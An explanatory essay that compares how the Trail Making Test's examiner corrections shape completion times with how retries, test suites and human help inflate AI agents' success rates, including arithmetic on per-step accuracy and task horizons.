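# The Trail Making Test and AI evaluations in which the model's errors are corrected

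## How the Trail Making Test and AI capability evaluations are scored

The Trail Making Test is a short pencil-and-paper test of attention, mental speed and the ability to switch between two sequences. Psychologists give it to people with head injuries, suspected dementia and many other conditions. *The Effects of Aging, Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury on Computerized Trail-Making* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) describes it as the third most widely used test in neuropsychology. The person draws a line through a set of circles in a fixed order, and the score is the time taken to complete the whole trail. When the person makes a mistake, the examiner points it out and the person corrects it while the stopwatch keeps running.

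An AI capability evaluation measures what an AI system can do, usually by giving it a series of tasks and counting the ones it completes. Many of these evaluations allow the system's mistakes to be corrected along the way. A program may run the system's code and send back an error message, or a person may step in when the work stalls. A task that ends up correct usually counts as a success. In both fields, a single score can combine the test-taker's own work with errors that someone or something else caught. The Trail Making Test has much simpler rules, which have been in clinical use for decades.

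### The test and its instructions

Each part of the test is a sheet with 25 scattered circles. On Part A, the circles contain the numbers 1 to 25, and the person connects them in ascending order. On Part B, they contain the numbers 1 to 13 and the letters A to L, and the person alternates between the two series in ascending order, 1-A-2-B-3-C and so on up to 12-L-13. The person completes a practice sheet before each part so that the examiner can check that they understand the order before timing begins.

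Examiners ask people to work quickly. The script in *Year 11 Trails A & B*, a protocol from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, includes the sentence "Draw the lines as fast as you can" and forbids lifting the pencil. In *Trail Making Test A and B*, a study of 911 adults living independently, Tombaugh (2004) asked people to be accurate as well as quick. With either wording, errors affect the score only by adding to the completion time.

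Each part is scored in seconds, and a higher score means worse performance. The University of Louisville's *Trail Making Test (TMT) Parts A & B*, an instruction sheet for examiners, gives averages of 29 seconds for Part A and 75 for Part B, and lists times above 78 seconds on Part A and 273 on Part B as deficient. Age makes a large difference. Tombaugh's participants aged 18 to 24 averaged 23 seconds on Part A and 49 on Part B, while those aged 85 to 89 with no more than twelve years of schooling averaged 58 and 168.

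The usual time limit is five minutes. Scheffels, Ballasch and colleagues (2023) write in *The Influence of Age, Gender and Education on Neuropsychological Test Scores* that some authors proposed this limit to spare patients frustration and keep the test short. Practice varies. *Adherence to Healthy Dietary Patterns and Cognitive Performance*, a study of diet that used the test, allowed 180 seconds for Part A and 300 for Part B. According to Strokengine's *Trail Making Test (TMT)*, a guide for stroke clinicians, people who run out of time on Part B get a score of 300 or 301 seconds even though they haven't finished the trail.

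### What happens after a mistake

Suppose a person on Part B reaches circle 12 and draws a line straight to 13, skipping L, which should come next. Università degli Studi di Padova's *Trail Making Test (TMT)*, an Italian library guide to the test, describes this jump as the typical impulsive error among people with head injuries. Since 13 is the last circle, the person may well think the test is over.

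The examiner, who has been following every connection, points out the jump. In the standard procedure, as Woods and colleagues describe it, the examiner stops the person, crosses out the wrong line and makes sure the person goes back to the last correct circle, here 12. The person searches again, finds L and draws the line to it. The examiner keeps the watch running until the person reaches 13.

The clock keeps running during a correction, while the examiner notices the mistake and speaks, the pencil travels back, and the person looks for the right circle. If a mistake and its correction add six seconds to a trail that would otherwise have taken 80, the score is 86. *Enhancing older adult financial decision making through the use of self-evaluation worksheets* (Denburg, Collins and colleagues, 2022) calls the time that corrections take the penalty for errors. The classic score includes no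 other penalty and no error count, although some later protocols do count errors. NHLBI staff, for example, record the errors and the number of circles connected as well as the time.

The *completion time* is the time from start to correct finish, including time spent making and correcting errors. *Correction in place* means repairing an error when it occurs and resuming from the last correct point. In the Trail Making Test, the person keeps the correct connections made before the error and does not start the sheet again.

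Correcting an error involves *detection*, which is noticing that an error has occurred and where, and *repair*, which is replacing the error with a correct step. In the paper version of the Trail Making Test, the examiner detects errors but never draws the missing line, so the person taking the test repairs them.

Computer versions divide the work of correcting errors a little differently. In Woods and colleagues' version, a wrong circle flashes red for about a second, the software erases the line, and the cursor returns to the last correct circle. One man in their study clicked just outside circle 5 and moved on to 6. The program sent him back to 4, and he took a roundabout path through circle 7 before he reached 5. The software had undone his mistake, but he still had to find the right circle himself. *A Multimodal Dataset to Investigate Task-Evoked Negative BOLD Response and Neurodegeneration*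 describes a tablet version that gives more help. It blocks progress after a mistake and highlights the correct path in yellow, so the person has little to do except follow it.

### From the Army's rule to Reitan's

The Trail Making Test is older than its rule for correcting errors. Rosin (1987), in *An Investigation into the Use of the Trail Making Test with Children*, traces it to the Taylor Number Series, in which people joined the numbers 1 to 50 on a sheet of paper. A modified version appeared in 1938 as a test of "distributed attention" and later became the Partington Pathways Test. *Attention/Working Memory and Executive Function in Parkinson's Disease* credits this version to the psychologists Partington and Leiter. In 1944 the US War Department added the test to the Army Individual Test Battery, where it got its present name.

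Army examiners did not point out mistakes. According to Rosin, they took the sheet away if a person went more than three numbers past an error without correcting it. According to the Università degli Studi di Padova guide, the examiner removed the sheet after three uncorrected errors and otherwise scored each part on a ten-point scale based on time. In both accounts, people had to find their own mistakes, and the examiner stopped those who could not.

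In 1946 the psychologist Armitage, who was studying patients with brain injuries, let everyone finish the test to collect as much data as possible. According to the Italian guide, an uncorrected error still brought a score of zero. Rosin reports that Armitage also found patients with brain damage less able than other people to recognise and correct their errors, which bears on who should detect them.

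The rule in use today came from Ralph Reitan, the American neuropsychologist who brought the Army's test into clinical practice. Previously, whether a person reached the end of the sheet depended on noticing their own mistakes. Reitan had examiners point out errors as they occurred, so that every patient could finish with a correct trail and the score could be based on time alone. The year of the change is uncertain. The Università degli Studi di Padova guide credits Reitan with it but gives no date, and Rosin traces the most widely used method of administration to a manual that Reitan drafted in 1956. The mid-1950s therefore seem likely, though the manual may have recorded a practice that Reitan's examiners already followed.

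Reitan gave clinicians a reason to use the test in 1955, when he found that patients with brain damage did significantly worse than a control group on Part A, on Part B and on the two together. A much larger sample in 1958 gave the same result. The cut-off scores for brain damage from that work, as reproduced by Strokengine, were 40 seconds on Part A and 92 seconds on Part B. Many healthy older people are slower than this. In Tombaugh's sample of healthy people, the median times for those aged 75 to 79 with twelve years of schooling or less were 50 seconds on Part A and 120 seconds on Part B. Clinicians now instead compare a patient's time with the times of people of similar age and, especially for Part B, similar education.

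Tombaugh's examiners followed the same correction rule, sending people back to the circle where an error began, so those comparison times come from people whose mistakes an examiner caught. A new patient's time is comparable with theirs because an examiner catches the new patient's mistakes too.

### The terms of AI evaluation

In AI evaluations, a *model* is the trained AI system itself. A language model, for instance, takes in text and produces text, but cannot open a file or run a program by itself. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, feedback and further attempts. An *agent* is a model and a scaffold that together carry out work in a series of steps. A *task* is a piece of work with a stated goal and a way to tell whether the result is correct. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The usual score is the *success rate*,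 the share of tasks with a correct result.

An agent may be asked to fix a fault in a computer program. The model reads the code and writes a change, and the scaffold then runs a test suite, which is a set of automatic checks on how the program behaves. If a check fails, the evaluation's rules may require the evaluators to record a failure immediately. The rules may instead allow a *retry*, in which the model starts again from scratch or tries again after seeing the message from the failed check. They may also allow *human intervention*, in which a person gives a hint, clears an obstacle or rewrites the faulty line.

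A *corrector* is whoever or whatever finds or repairs errors. The examiner is the corrector in the Trail Making Test. In an AI evaluation it can be a test suite, a scaffold, a second model or a person, and one evaluation may have several.

*Unaided capability* is what the model achieves with a stated minimal scaffold when nothing outside the model finds or repairs its errors. The scaffold is necessary because a model without one could not attempt to repair a program. A model that finds a mistake by rereading its own work is still unaided. *System capability* is what the model and its corrector achieve together.

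An AI agent's *first-attempt score*, the share of tasks it finishes correctly with no retry or outside correction, can be much lower than its success rate after correction. For example, an agent might attempt 100 tasks and finish 60 correctly on the first try. A test suite rejects the other 40, the model receives the error messages and tries again, and 25 more succeed. The first-attempt score is 60 percent, and the success rate after correction is 85 percent. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who sees only the 85 percent cannot work out the first-attempt score.

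### The same question in both fields

The table sets the clinical test beside two common arrangements in AI evaluation.

| | Trail Making Test | Agent with a test suite | Agent with a human helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The person | The model, through its scaffold | The model, through its scaffold |
| Who detects errors | The examiner | The test suite | The helper |
| Who repairs them | The person | The model | The model or the helper |
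| What an error costs | Seconds on the clock | Another attempt, with its computing time and expense | The helper's time, and often another attempt |
| What evaluators report | Completion time | Success rate, sometimes with the number of attempts | Success rate, sometimes with a note of the help |

The resemblance is closest in the second and third columns of the table, where an outside party detects the error and the test-taker repairs it. Even there, corrections affect the scores differently. Every correction in the Trail Making Test adds to the completion time that the examiner records. In a success rate, a task solved on the fifth attempt counts the same as one solved on the first, and the four failures don't appear unless the evaluators report them separately.

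Correction also varies much more in AI evaluation than in the Trail Making Test. Examiners differ somewhat in how quickly they catch and correct a mistake, but they all follow roughly the same rule, and the test's norms depend on it. An AI agent may see only the word "failed", or an engineer may rewrite part of the code for it, so two agents with the same success rate may have had very different amounts of help.

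Psychologists read a completion time as a measure of the person, even though an examiner found the mistakes. An AI score obtained with correction, such as the 85 percent in the example, could likewise be read as a measure of the model alone, or of the model together with whatever corrects it. If the score depends on the correction, someone who uses that agent on similar work without a test suite to check it could see it complete 60 tasks in a hundred rather than 85.

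## What a completion time contains and what it leaves out

A person who takes 86 seconds on Part B of the Trail Making Test spends some of that time looking for the next circle, some moving the pencil, and some making mistakes and going back. An examiner with a stopwatch records only the total. A computer can time each activity separately, and calculating with those times helps determine whether the score describes the person alone or the person together with the examiner.

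### Search, movement and errors

Woods and colleagues gave their computer version of the test to 165 healthy adults aged 18 to 82, who connected the circles with a mouse. The software divided each completion time into three parts. *Search time* is the pause at each circle while the person looks for the next one, before they start to draw. *Movement time* runs from the start of the line to the click inside the next circle. *Error time* is the delay that mistakes add, including a one-second signal after each wrong choice.

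| Average per person | Part A | Part B |
|---|---|---|
| Search time | 9.5 s (25.5%) | 16.4 s (27.0%) |
| Movement time | 25.6 s (68.5%) | 38.8 s (63.8%) |
| Error time | 2.2 s (6.0%) | 5.6 s (9.2%) |
| Completion time | 37.4 s | 60.8 s |

People spent almost two thirds of Part B moving the mouse, although psychologists usually describe it as a test of mental flexibility. The split between movement time and search time is imperfect, because someone who sets off before finding the next circle does part of the searching on the way. Even so, movement clearly accounts for a large part of the score. Older people took somewhat longer to find the circles, but most of their slowing was in drawing. On Part B, age had a correlation of 0.54 with movement time and only 0.22 with search time, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

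Clinicians often subtract a person's Part A time from their Part B time to isolate the extra time needed to switch between numbers and letters. In the study by Woods and colleagues, which used trails of equal length, the difference averaged 23.4 seconds, of which 13.2 came from movement, 6.9 from search and 3.4 from errors. About a seventh of the time that would be attributed to switching was therefore lost to mistakes. On Reitan's paper sheets, the Part B trail is 32 percent longer than the Part A trail, so the difference also includes time spent drawing the extra length.

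Participants made an average of 0.63 errors on Part A and 1.31 on Part B. Each error added 3.56 seconds on Part A and 4.25 seconds on Part B. Most errors were near misses, in which the person clicked just outside a circle and moved on. On Part B, some people also forgot to alternate between numbers and letters.

These averages understate the importance of errors, because errors are spread unevenly across participants. On Part B, 46 percent of participants made no errors. The other 54 percent made about 2.4 errors each and lost around ten seconds to them. Clinicians use the test to compare people, so the differences between people matter more than the average share. Error time had a correlation of 0.82 with completion time on Part B, although it made up less than a tenth of the total. Some of that correlation is automatic, because completion time includes error time. But search time is a much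 larger part of the total, and its correlation with completion time was only 0.43.

Even with error time subtracted, people who took longer on Part B tended to make more errors, with a correlation of 0.46. A long completion time on Part B is therefore often a sign of errors, partly because errors take time and partly because the people who make them tend to be slower anyway.

Woods and colleagues also tested 28 patients with traumatic brain injury, most of whom had mild injuries. The patients averaged 68.2 seconds on Part B, 7.4 seconds more than the healthy participants. Errors accounted for 4.1 of those extra seconds, more than search and movement together, but completion time alone would not have distinguished the time lost to errors from slower performance. The raw comparison is rough because the patients were younger on average than the healthy group.

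A total time can also hide how much of it was spent searching and how much moving. In another experiment, 50 healthy volunteers pretended to have a brain injury. Their average time on Part A rose from 30.3 seconds in their first honest session to 47.8, and 44 percent of them had times slow enough to count as abnormal. Their search time almost doubled, from 8.6 to 16.5 seconds, while their movement time rose by about a third. This difference helped Woods and colleagues distinguish them from people who were genuinely slow.

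### The examiner's part in the score

In the paper version of the test, a human examiner does the work of this software, and examiners differ, including in when they start the clock. According to Woods and colleagues, most start it when they give the command to begin, but Scheffels and colleagues say the usual practice is to start when the person draws the first line. This choice changes everyone's score by about a second, whether or not they make mistakes.

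The examiner has more influence on the completion time when the person makes errors. The examiner has to follow every line as it is drawn, and if the examiner notices a wrong turn late, the person draws further in the wrong direction. Some examiners accept a line that passes slightly outside a circle, while others treat it as an error and send the person back. Examiners also respond differently when someone turns the paper, lifts the pencil or tries to rub out a line, and some remove the eraser from the pencil beforehand. Woods and colleagues conclude that a completion time depends on when and how efficiently the examiner corrects errors, as well as on the person's ability.

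The size of this effect matters to clinicians because they judge a patient's time against published norms. Woods and colleagues compiled 13 normative samples from studies published since 1998, and the average time on Part B ranged from 54.3 to 157.7 seconds. Examiners don't account for that whole range, because the samples also differed in age. The fastest had an average age of 21 and the slowest an average age of 72. Estimates of how much Part B times increase with age run from 0.6 to 1.6 seconds per year, which over 51 years would account for 31 to 82 seconds of the 103-second gap.

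Education explains some of the rest. In some studies, people with a primary school education and people with a college education differed on Part B by as much as people 10 to 15 years apart in age. Tombaugh therefore divided the norms into 11 age groups and two levels of schooling.

Comparing samples of similar people gives a better idea of how much the examiner affects completion times. Three of the 13 samples had an average age of about 72, and their average times on Part B were 81.5, 107.3 and 157.7 seconds, but they came from different populations and may have differed in schooling. Different examiners also tested two German groups that were more closely matched, with average ages of 48.9 and 47.4 and almost identical schooling. One group averaged 25.7 seconds on Part A and 68.8 on Part B, and the other averaged 30.0 and 73.0.

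The German groups differed by about four seconds on each part. If the examiners had differed mainly in how they corrected errors, the gap should have been wider on Part B, where people make more errors. A similar gap on both parts fits better with something that affects both, such as when the examiners started the clock. It may also reflect a difference between the groups that age and schooling do not capture.

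All of this evidence is indirect, because Woods and colleagues inferred the examiner's influence from differences between samples rather than having several examiners test the same people. *Trail Making Test: Issues in Normative Data Selection*, a review of published norms, also names differences in administration as a possible cause of the variation between studies. It found that the studies varied too much to be pooled into one set of norms, and advised clinicians to choose the sample that most resembles the patient.

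If examiners cause part of the variation, replacing them with software should reduce it. Woods and colleagues tested another 50 people and compared their results with the norms from the first 165. After adjustment for age and computer use, the new group's average was within about 0.2 standard deviations of the first group's on both parts. This is encouraging, but both groups came from the same laboratory. A stronger test would compare the software's results across several sites.

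### Two people with the same time

The parts of a completion time can be written as a sum:

T = S + M + n × c

Here T is the completion time, S is search time, M is movement time, n is the number of errors and c is the average time each error adds. The examiner affects c by how quickly they correct errors, and n by what they count as an error. The stopwatch measures only T, and many combinations of S, M, n and c produce the same T.

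Suppose Anna and Ben both finish Part B in 80 seconds. Anna makes no errors, so she spends all 80 seconds on search and movement. Ben makes four errors, which add 4.25 seconds each, or 17 seconds in total, so he spends only 63 seconds on search and movement. They get the same classic score, even though Ben is considerably faster than Anna between errors and keeps losing his place.

A slower examiner might need eight seconds for each correction. Anna would still score 80, but Ben would score 63 + 4 × 8 = 95. If that examiner was also lenient and let two of Ben's near misses pass, he would score 79 and come out slightly ahead of her. Ben would have drawn much the same lines each time. (On a real sheet the cost of an error is less regular than this, partly because crossed-out lines clutter the page and make later circles harder to find.)

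Anna's time would have been the same if the examiner had said nothing. Ben's depended on the examiner noticing his four mistakes and on how quickly the examiner responded. Completion times therefore vary in how much they describe the person alone, and a clinician who has only the time cannot tell whether it depended on the examiner.

### What error counts add

Some neuropsychologists have long argued that clinicians should record patterns like Anna's and Ben's. *Marrying Past and Present Neuropsychology* (Diaz-Orueta, Blanco-Campal and colleagues, 2020) describes an approach that the neuropsychologist Edith Kaplan developed in Boston. The examiner records how a person goes about a test and what mistakes they make, as well as the final score, because different impairments can produce the same poor score. Part B is an example, since psychologists disagree about whether it mainly measures mental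 flexibility, switching or the speed of visual processing. Critics have objected that the approach's users did too little statistical work to show that their error measures were sound, though researchers have since begun to produce norms for errors on some tests.

One of the clearest findings in favour of counting errors comes from psychiatry. In *Trail making test errors and executive function in schizophrenia and depression*, Mahurin, Velligan and colleagues (2006) compared 30 patients with schizophrenia, 30 with major depression and 30 healthy people. Both groups of patients were slower than the healthy group, but only the patients with schizophrenia made significantly more errors, which completion times alone would not have shown. They made more tracking errors in particular, one of three types that the researchers defined in advance.

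Time and errors were also related to different symptoms and cognitive tests. In a larger group of 84 patients with schizophrenia, completion time was most closely related to ratings of withdrawal and slowing, and errors to ratings of disorganised thinking. Part B time was related to a test in which people scan a page and cross out digits, while Part B errors were related to tests of mental tracking and working memory. Errors therefore seem to provide information that completion time does not.

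If the examiners followed the standard rule for correcting mistakes, each error added to the completion time as well as the error count, so part of the schizophrenia group's slowness was time spent on correction. The depressed patients' slowness would then have come mostly from search and movement. But with 30 people in each group, a modest increase in the depressed patients' errors could easily have failed to reach statistical significance.

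*Eye movements during the Iowa Gambling Task in Parkinson's disease*, a study of early Parkinson's disease, found a similar separation within one group of patients. The patients were slower than healthy people on both parts of the test but made more errors only on Part B, where they had to switch between numbers and letters. The analysis of Part B included only 20 patients, after the researchers excluded two extreme values.

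### Errors and damage to the frontal lobes

Clinicians have often used Part B to look for damage to the frontal lobes, the front part of the brain, which has a large role in planning and switching between tasks. Whether the test can detect such damage has been in dispute for decades, and much of the dispute is about errors.

In *The trail making test*, Stuss and colleagues (2001) compared people with frontal damage, people with damage elsewhere in the brain and healthy controls. The frontal groups were notably slow, but errors were more useful than completion time for sorting the patients. In this sample, every patient who made more than one error on Part B had frontal damage.

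Kopp, Rösser and colleagues (2015), in *Errors on the Trail Making Test Are Associated with Right Hemispheric Frontal Lobe Damage*, tested the idea more precisely. They studied 30 people who had recently had a first stroke in the right half of the brain. The examiner corrected errors under the standard rule, and all the patients finished. The researchers then divided the brain scans into tiny cubes. For each cube where at least three patients had damage, they tested whether those patients did worse than the others.

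The number of errors on Part B was related to damage in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the top and side of the frontal lobe. Completion time was not significantly related to damage in any area, on either part of the test. Each patient's time included the seconds spent on errors and corrections, but the researchers found the link only when they counted the errors separately. Errors were common enough to be worth counting, since 43 percent of these patients made two or more on Part B.

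Kopp and colleagues also separated two kinds of error. In a shifting error, the person fails to alternate, for example by going from A to B instead of A to 2. In a sequencing error, the person alternates correctly but skips ahead, for example from A to 3. Both kinds were related to damage in roughly the same area, so the distinction did not help locate the injury. Patients failed to shift from a letter to a number more often than from a number to a letter, though the researchers did not test that difference statistically.

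Most of the study's patients had frontal damage, because the researchers wanted to map it, so the study had little power to detect whether damage further back produces errors too. Thirty patients is also a small sample for ruling out a relationship with time.

*Limitations of the Trail Making Test Part-B in Assessing Frontal Executive Dysfunction* (Chan, MacPherson and colleagues, 2015) compared patients with frontal damage to patients with damage elsewhere, which Kopp and colleagues could not do. It used existing records from 55 frontal patients, 27 patients with damage elsewhere and 70 healthy people, all of whom had taken Part B under the standard procedure. The healthy group averaged 67 seconds, the frontal patients 90 and the other patients 97. Both patient groups were also more likely than the healthy group to make an error, but neither time nor errors distinguished the two patient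 groups. For time, a statistical analysis designed to weigh evidence for "no difference" gave odds of 31 to 1 that the patient groups did not differ.

The finding about second errors was not replicated either. Four of the 27 patients without frontal damage made more than one error, compared with five of the 55 with frontal damage. Chan and colleagues point out that Stuss and colleagues had only 13 patients in their non-frontal group. If about 15 percent of such patients make repeated errors, as in the later study, a group of 13 would include no such cases about one time in eight, so the earlier result could easily have been due to chance. The earlier study's groups also differed in other ways, since more than a third of the frontal patients had damage on both sides of the brain or injuries from trauma, and the non-frontal patients had neither.

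Chan and colleagues have the stronger evidence on whether errors can show where damage lies, because they compared the two kinds of patient directly and in larger numbers. A clinician should not conclude from two errors on Part B that a patient has frontal damage. Kopp and colleagues' result still supports a narrower claim, that among people with right-sided strokes, mostly frontal, the error count, but not the completion time, was related to the site of the damage.

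### The case for time alone

Reitan's score does not record errors, and one good reason for this is that healthy people make few of them. In the studies of the paper test that Woods and colleagues reviewed, the average was between 0 and 0.3 errors on Part A and between 0.2 and 0.8 on Part B. In Chan and colleagues' healthy group, 87 percent made no errors on Part B and only one person out of 70 made two. Error counts therefore cannot rank most healthy people, while completion time differs for almost everyone.

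This argument is weaker for the people who most often take the test. *Normative Data of the Trail Making Test Among Urban Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, a Japanese study with more than 1,900 participants, found that 6.7 percent made an error on Part A and 48.2 percent made one on Part B. Errors are rare on Part A at any age, but they are common on Part B among older people and patients like those in Kopp and colleagues' study.

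A more serious objection is that error counts change too much within ten minutes to be good evidence about a lasting trait. Among Woods and colleagues' 165 participants, the number of errors on Part A had almost no relationship to the number on Part B, with a correlation of 0.02, while the correlation for completion times was 0.55.

That result could also mean that the error counts on Parts A and B have little in common because they partly measure different things. Most errors on Part A were near misses with the mouse, whereas errors on Part B also included failures to alternate, which cannot happen on Part A. The small counts make the problem worse, since one error can turn a perfect sheet into an average one. Under either reading, an error count from one sheet deserves much less confidence than a completion time.

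The newest evidence comes from Kourtesis, Ioakeimidou and colleagues (2026), in *Validity, diagnostic accuracy, and feasibility of trail making test in virtual reality*. They tested 84 Greek adults aged 60 to 89, half of whom had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment, a decline in mental abilities that does not yet prevent independent living. Everyone took the paper test, with an examiner who corrected errors in the standard way, and a version in a virtual reality headset. For each score, the researchers calculated the probability that a randomly chosen person with impairment scores worse than a randomly chosen healthy person. A probability of 0.5 means the score separates the two groups no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

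On the paper test, Part B time scored 0.762 and Part B errors scored 0.589. A cut-off of 117 seconds identified 36 of the 42 people with impairment but also flagged 17 of the 42 healthy people. A cut-off of two errors identified 15 people with impairment and flagged seven healthy people. For an examiner who uses the paper test to decide who needs a fuller assessment, these results support Reitan's choice, because the time cut-off identified more than twice as many people with impairment, though it also produced more false alarms.

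In the headset version, participants selected numbered and lettered cubes by pointing their head at each one for half a second. When they chose wrongly, the cube flashed red, the software recorded the error, and they continued from the last correct cube. On Part B, people with impairment made an average of 6.2 errors and healthy people made 1.5. Completion time no longer had an advantage over the error count, which separated the groups about as well (0.775 for errors and 0.764 for time).

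Kourtesis and colleagues suggest that the examiner's corrections keep error counts on the paper test close to zero, which leaves little room for the groups to differ. If so, error counts are weak partly because of how examiners give the test, and better recording could make them more useful. But the headset version changed more than how errors were recorded. Healthy people took 164 seconds on its Part B, compared with 111 on paper, so it may also have been harder. Both versions corrected errors in place, so correction alone cannot explain the difference. People's error counts in the two formats were barely related, with a correlation of 0.15, compared with 0.52 for completion times. The headset may have produced a different kind of mistake, such as letting the head rest on the wrong cube for too long.

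The improvement in the error score from paper to headset was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The healthy group also had about four more years of schooling, which by itself would make them faster on the test. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and education, the difference in errors between the groups stayed large in the headset but disappeared on paper. The difference in paper completion times shrank but remained.

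For the paper test, then, time is the better single score for detecting that something is wrong, but it is a poor guide to the cause, as the slow but accurate patients with depression show. Examiners already have to notice every error to correct it, so writing each one down would barely lengthen the test.

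## How correction turns failure into delay

When a person skips a circle on the Trail Making Test without noticing, the examiner's correction turns what would have been a wrong trail into a correct one finished a few seconds late. A short calculation shows how large a difference in accuracy those few seconds can hide, both on a trail with 24 connections and on the much longer tasks that AI agents attempt.

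### The arithmetic of correction in place

*Per-step accuracy*, written p, is the probability of getting a single step of a longer task right. If a task has n steps, each depending on the one before, the chance of completing all of them without an error is p^n. When nobody corrects errors, this is also the chance of finishing correctly, because one error spoils the result.

Now suppose that a corrector catches every error immediately and the person repeats the step until it is right. Everyone finishes. Each step takes 1/p attempts on average. One of those attempts is correct, so the average number of errors per step is 1/p − 1, which equals (1 − p)/p. If the task takes B seconds without errors and each error adds c seconds, the expected completion time is

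T = B + c × n(1 − p)/p

The table uses a base time of 55 seconds for 24 connections and adds 4.25 seconds per error. Both figures are close to the averages for healthy people on the computer version of Part B. The longer task has ten times as many steps and ten times the base time.

| Steps | Per-step accuracy | Chance of no errors | Expected errors | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 99% | 79% | 0.24 | 56 s |
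| 24 | 97% | 48% | 0.74 | 58 s |
| 240 | 99% | 9% | 2.4 | 560 s |
| 240 | 97% | 0.07% | 7.4 | 582 s |

On the short task without correction, the more accurate person is 1.6 times as likely to finish correctly. With correction, the two people's expected times differ by about two seconds, not much more than the difference that arises when examiners start the clock at different moments. On the long task, the more accurate person is 134 times as likely to finish without an error, but the expected times with correction still differ by less than 4 percent. The base time and the expected number of errors both grow in proportion to the number of steps, while the chance of an error-free run shrinks exponentially.

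Someone with very poor accuracy can still finish in an unremarkable time. A person who got only half the steps right would have about one chance in 17 million of drawing the whole trail without a mistake. With correction, that person would make 24 errors on average and finish in 157 seconds, well within the usual five-minute limit.

The calculation assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that one error doesn't make another more likely, that the corrector catches every error, and that each error adds the same delay. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the delay may be much longer, or the model may still fail the task.

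### Restarts and missed errors

The delay stays small because the person resumes from the last correct circle. If every error sent them back to the beginning, the 240-step task would take about 1,000 attempted steps on average at 99 percent accuracy and about 50,000 at 97 percent. With correction, the averages are 242 and 247. An evaluation that makes the model start over after each error therefore separates accurate models from inaccurate ones far more sharply than one that lets the model continue.

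A corrector that misses some errors leaves part of the original risk of failure. If it catches nine errors in ten, a model that gets 99 percent of steps right has a 78 percent chance of finishing the 240-step task correctly, and one that gets 97 percent right has a 48 percent chance. These are almost the same as the chances of finishing the 24-step task with no corrector, because the longer task produces ten times as many errors on average and a tenth of them go uncorrected.

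Errors in an agent's work can go uncorrected even when there are signs of them or another agent or a tool flags them. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude read the full logs of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72 percent of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in most of those no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but the response never removed the error. Because the sample included only failures, it cannot show how often correction works.

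### How far a model can get without correction

AI researchers use the same arithmetic to estimate how long a task a model can complete by itself. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set p^n equal to a chosen success rate s and solved for the number of steps:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

H is the *horizon*, the number of steps the model has probability s of completing without an error, and ln is the natural logarithm. For an even chance of success, an accuracy of 97 percent gives a horizon of 23 steps, 99 percent gives 69 and 99.9 percent gives 693. Small gains in accuracy near 100 percent therefore let the model complete much longer tasks. With every error corrected in place, the same gains would barely change the completion time.

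Sinha and colleagues present the formula as an illustration, because it assumes that accuracy is constant and independent and that the model never corrects itself. Other measures of horizon rest on different assumptions. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that this measure reflects the agent's own recovery from errors during a run.

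*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compared the p^n prediction with agents' actual success rates. In its tests, 19 models sent requests to simulated online services to do small jobs, such as renewing an expired login or fixing a rejected form, both singly and in chains of up to 20. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 percent of the single jobs, which predicts a success rate of about 35 percent on chains of 20, but it passed 72.7 percent of those chains. For all the models together, the predicted rate was 41.4 percent and the actual rate was 74.4 percent. These combined figures exclude two groups of chains that contained many no model could pass.

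Part of the gap comes from the grading. The benchmark checked only the last job in a chain and the earlier jobs it depended on. Successful runs on these 20-job chains made a median of 14 requests, so passing did not require 20 separate successes. Wan and colleagues also suggest that a model that can handle the start of a chain can usually handle the rest, so failures cluster in certain chains instead of occurring at random.

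Errors on the Trail Making Test are concentrated too. The healthy people who took the computer version of Part B averaged 1.31 errors. If they had all been equally accurate at every step, that average would mean about 95 percent accuracy per step, and 28 percent of them would have finished without an error. In fact, 46 percent did, so using the average error count underestimates how many people could manage without correction.

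This unevenness also makes it hard to tell whether a model becomes more or less reliable during a task. In 2025, the AI risk researcher Toby Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute the task would take a human. He changed his mind in 2026, after newer analyses suggested that the rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves behind both proposals cannot establish how the rate changes during a task, because they compare different tasks of different lengths.

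Suppose a model fails 1 percent of the steps in easy tasks and 10 percent in hard ones, and half the tasks are hard. At the first step, the average failure rate is 5.5 percent. After 20 steps, the model has failed most of the hard tasks, so its failure rate on the remaining tasks is only 2.2 percent. The model seems to have become more reliable, although its accuracy on each kind of task has not changed.

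Zhao therefore tested the same steps inside shorter and longer tasks. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, doubling the number of steps lowered average accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer lists of information in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. So a model's accuracy on a short task may overestimate p for a long one, even before the model has made any errors.

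### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether a model's accuracy depends on its earlier mistakes. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models had all the facts and a complete plan, so they only had to carry it out. Nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

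The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Some models were less accurate than at the start even when the whole history was correct, which suggests that the length of the conversation alone reduced their accuracy. Length had almost no effect on the largest models, those with more than 200 billion parameters, but they also became less accurate as the share of errors in their history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*, and suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue the pattern of the preceding text.

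These models answered directly. Qwen3 models in thinking mode write out their reasoning before answering, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the software removed their old reasoning from the conversation and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. The models that answered directly also did better when the researchers showed them only the most recent turns.

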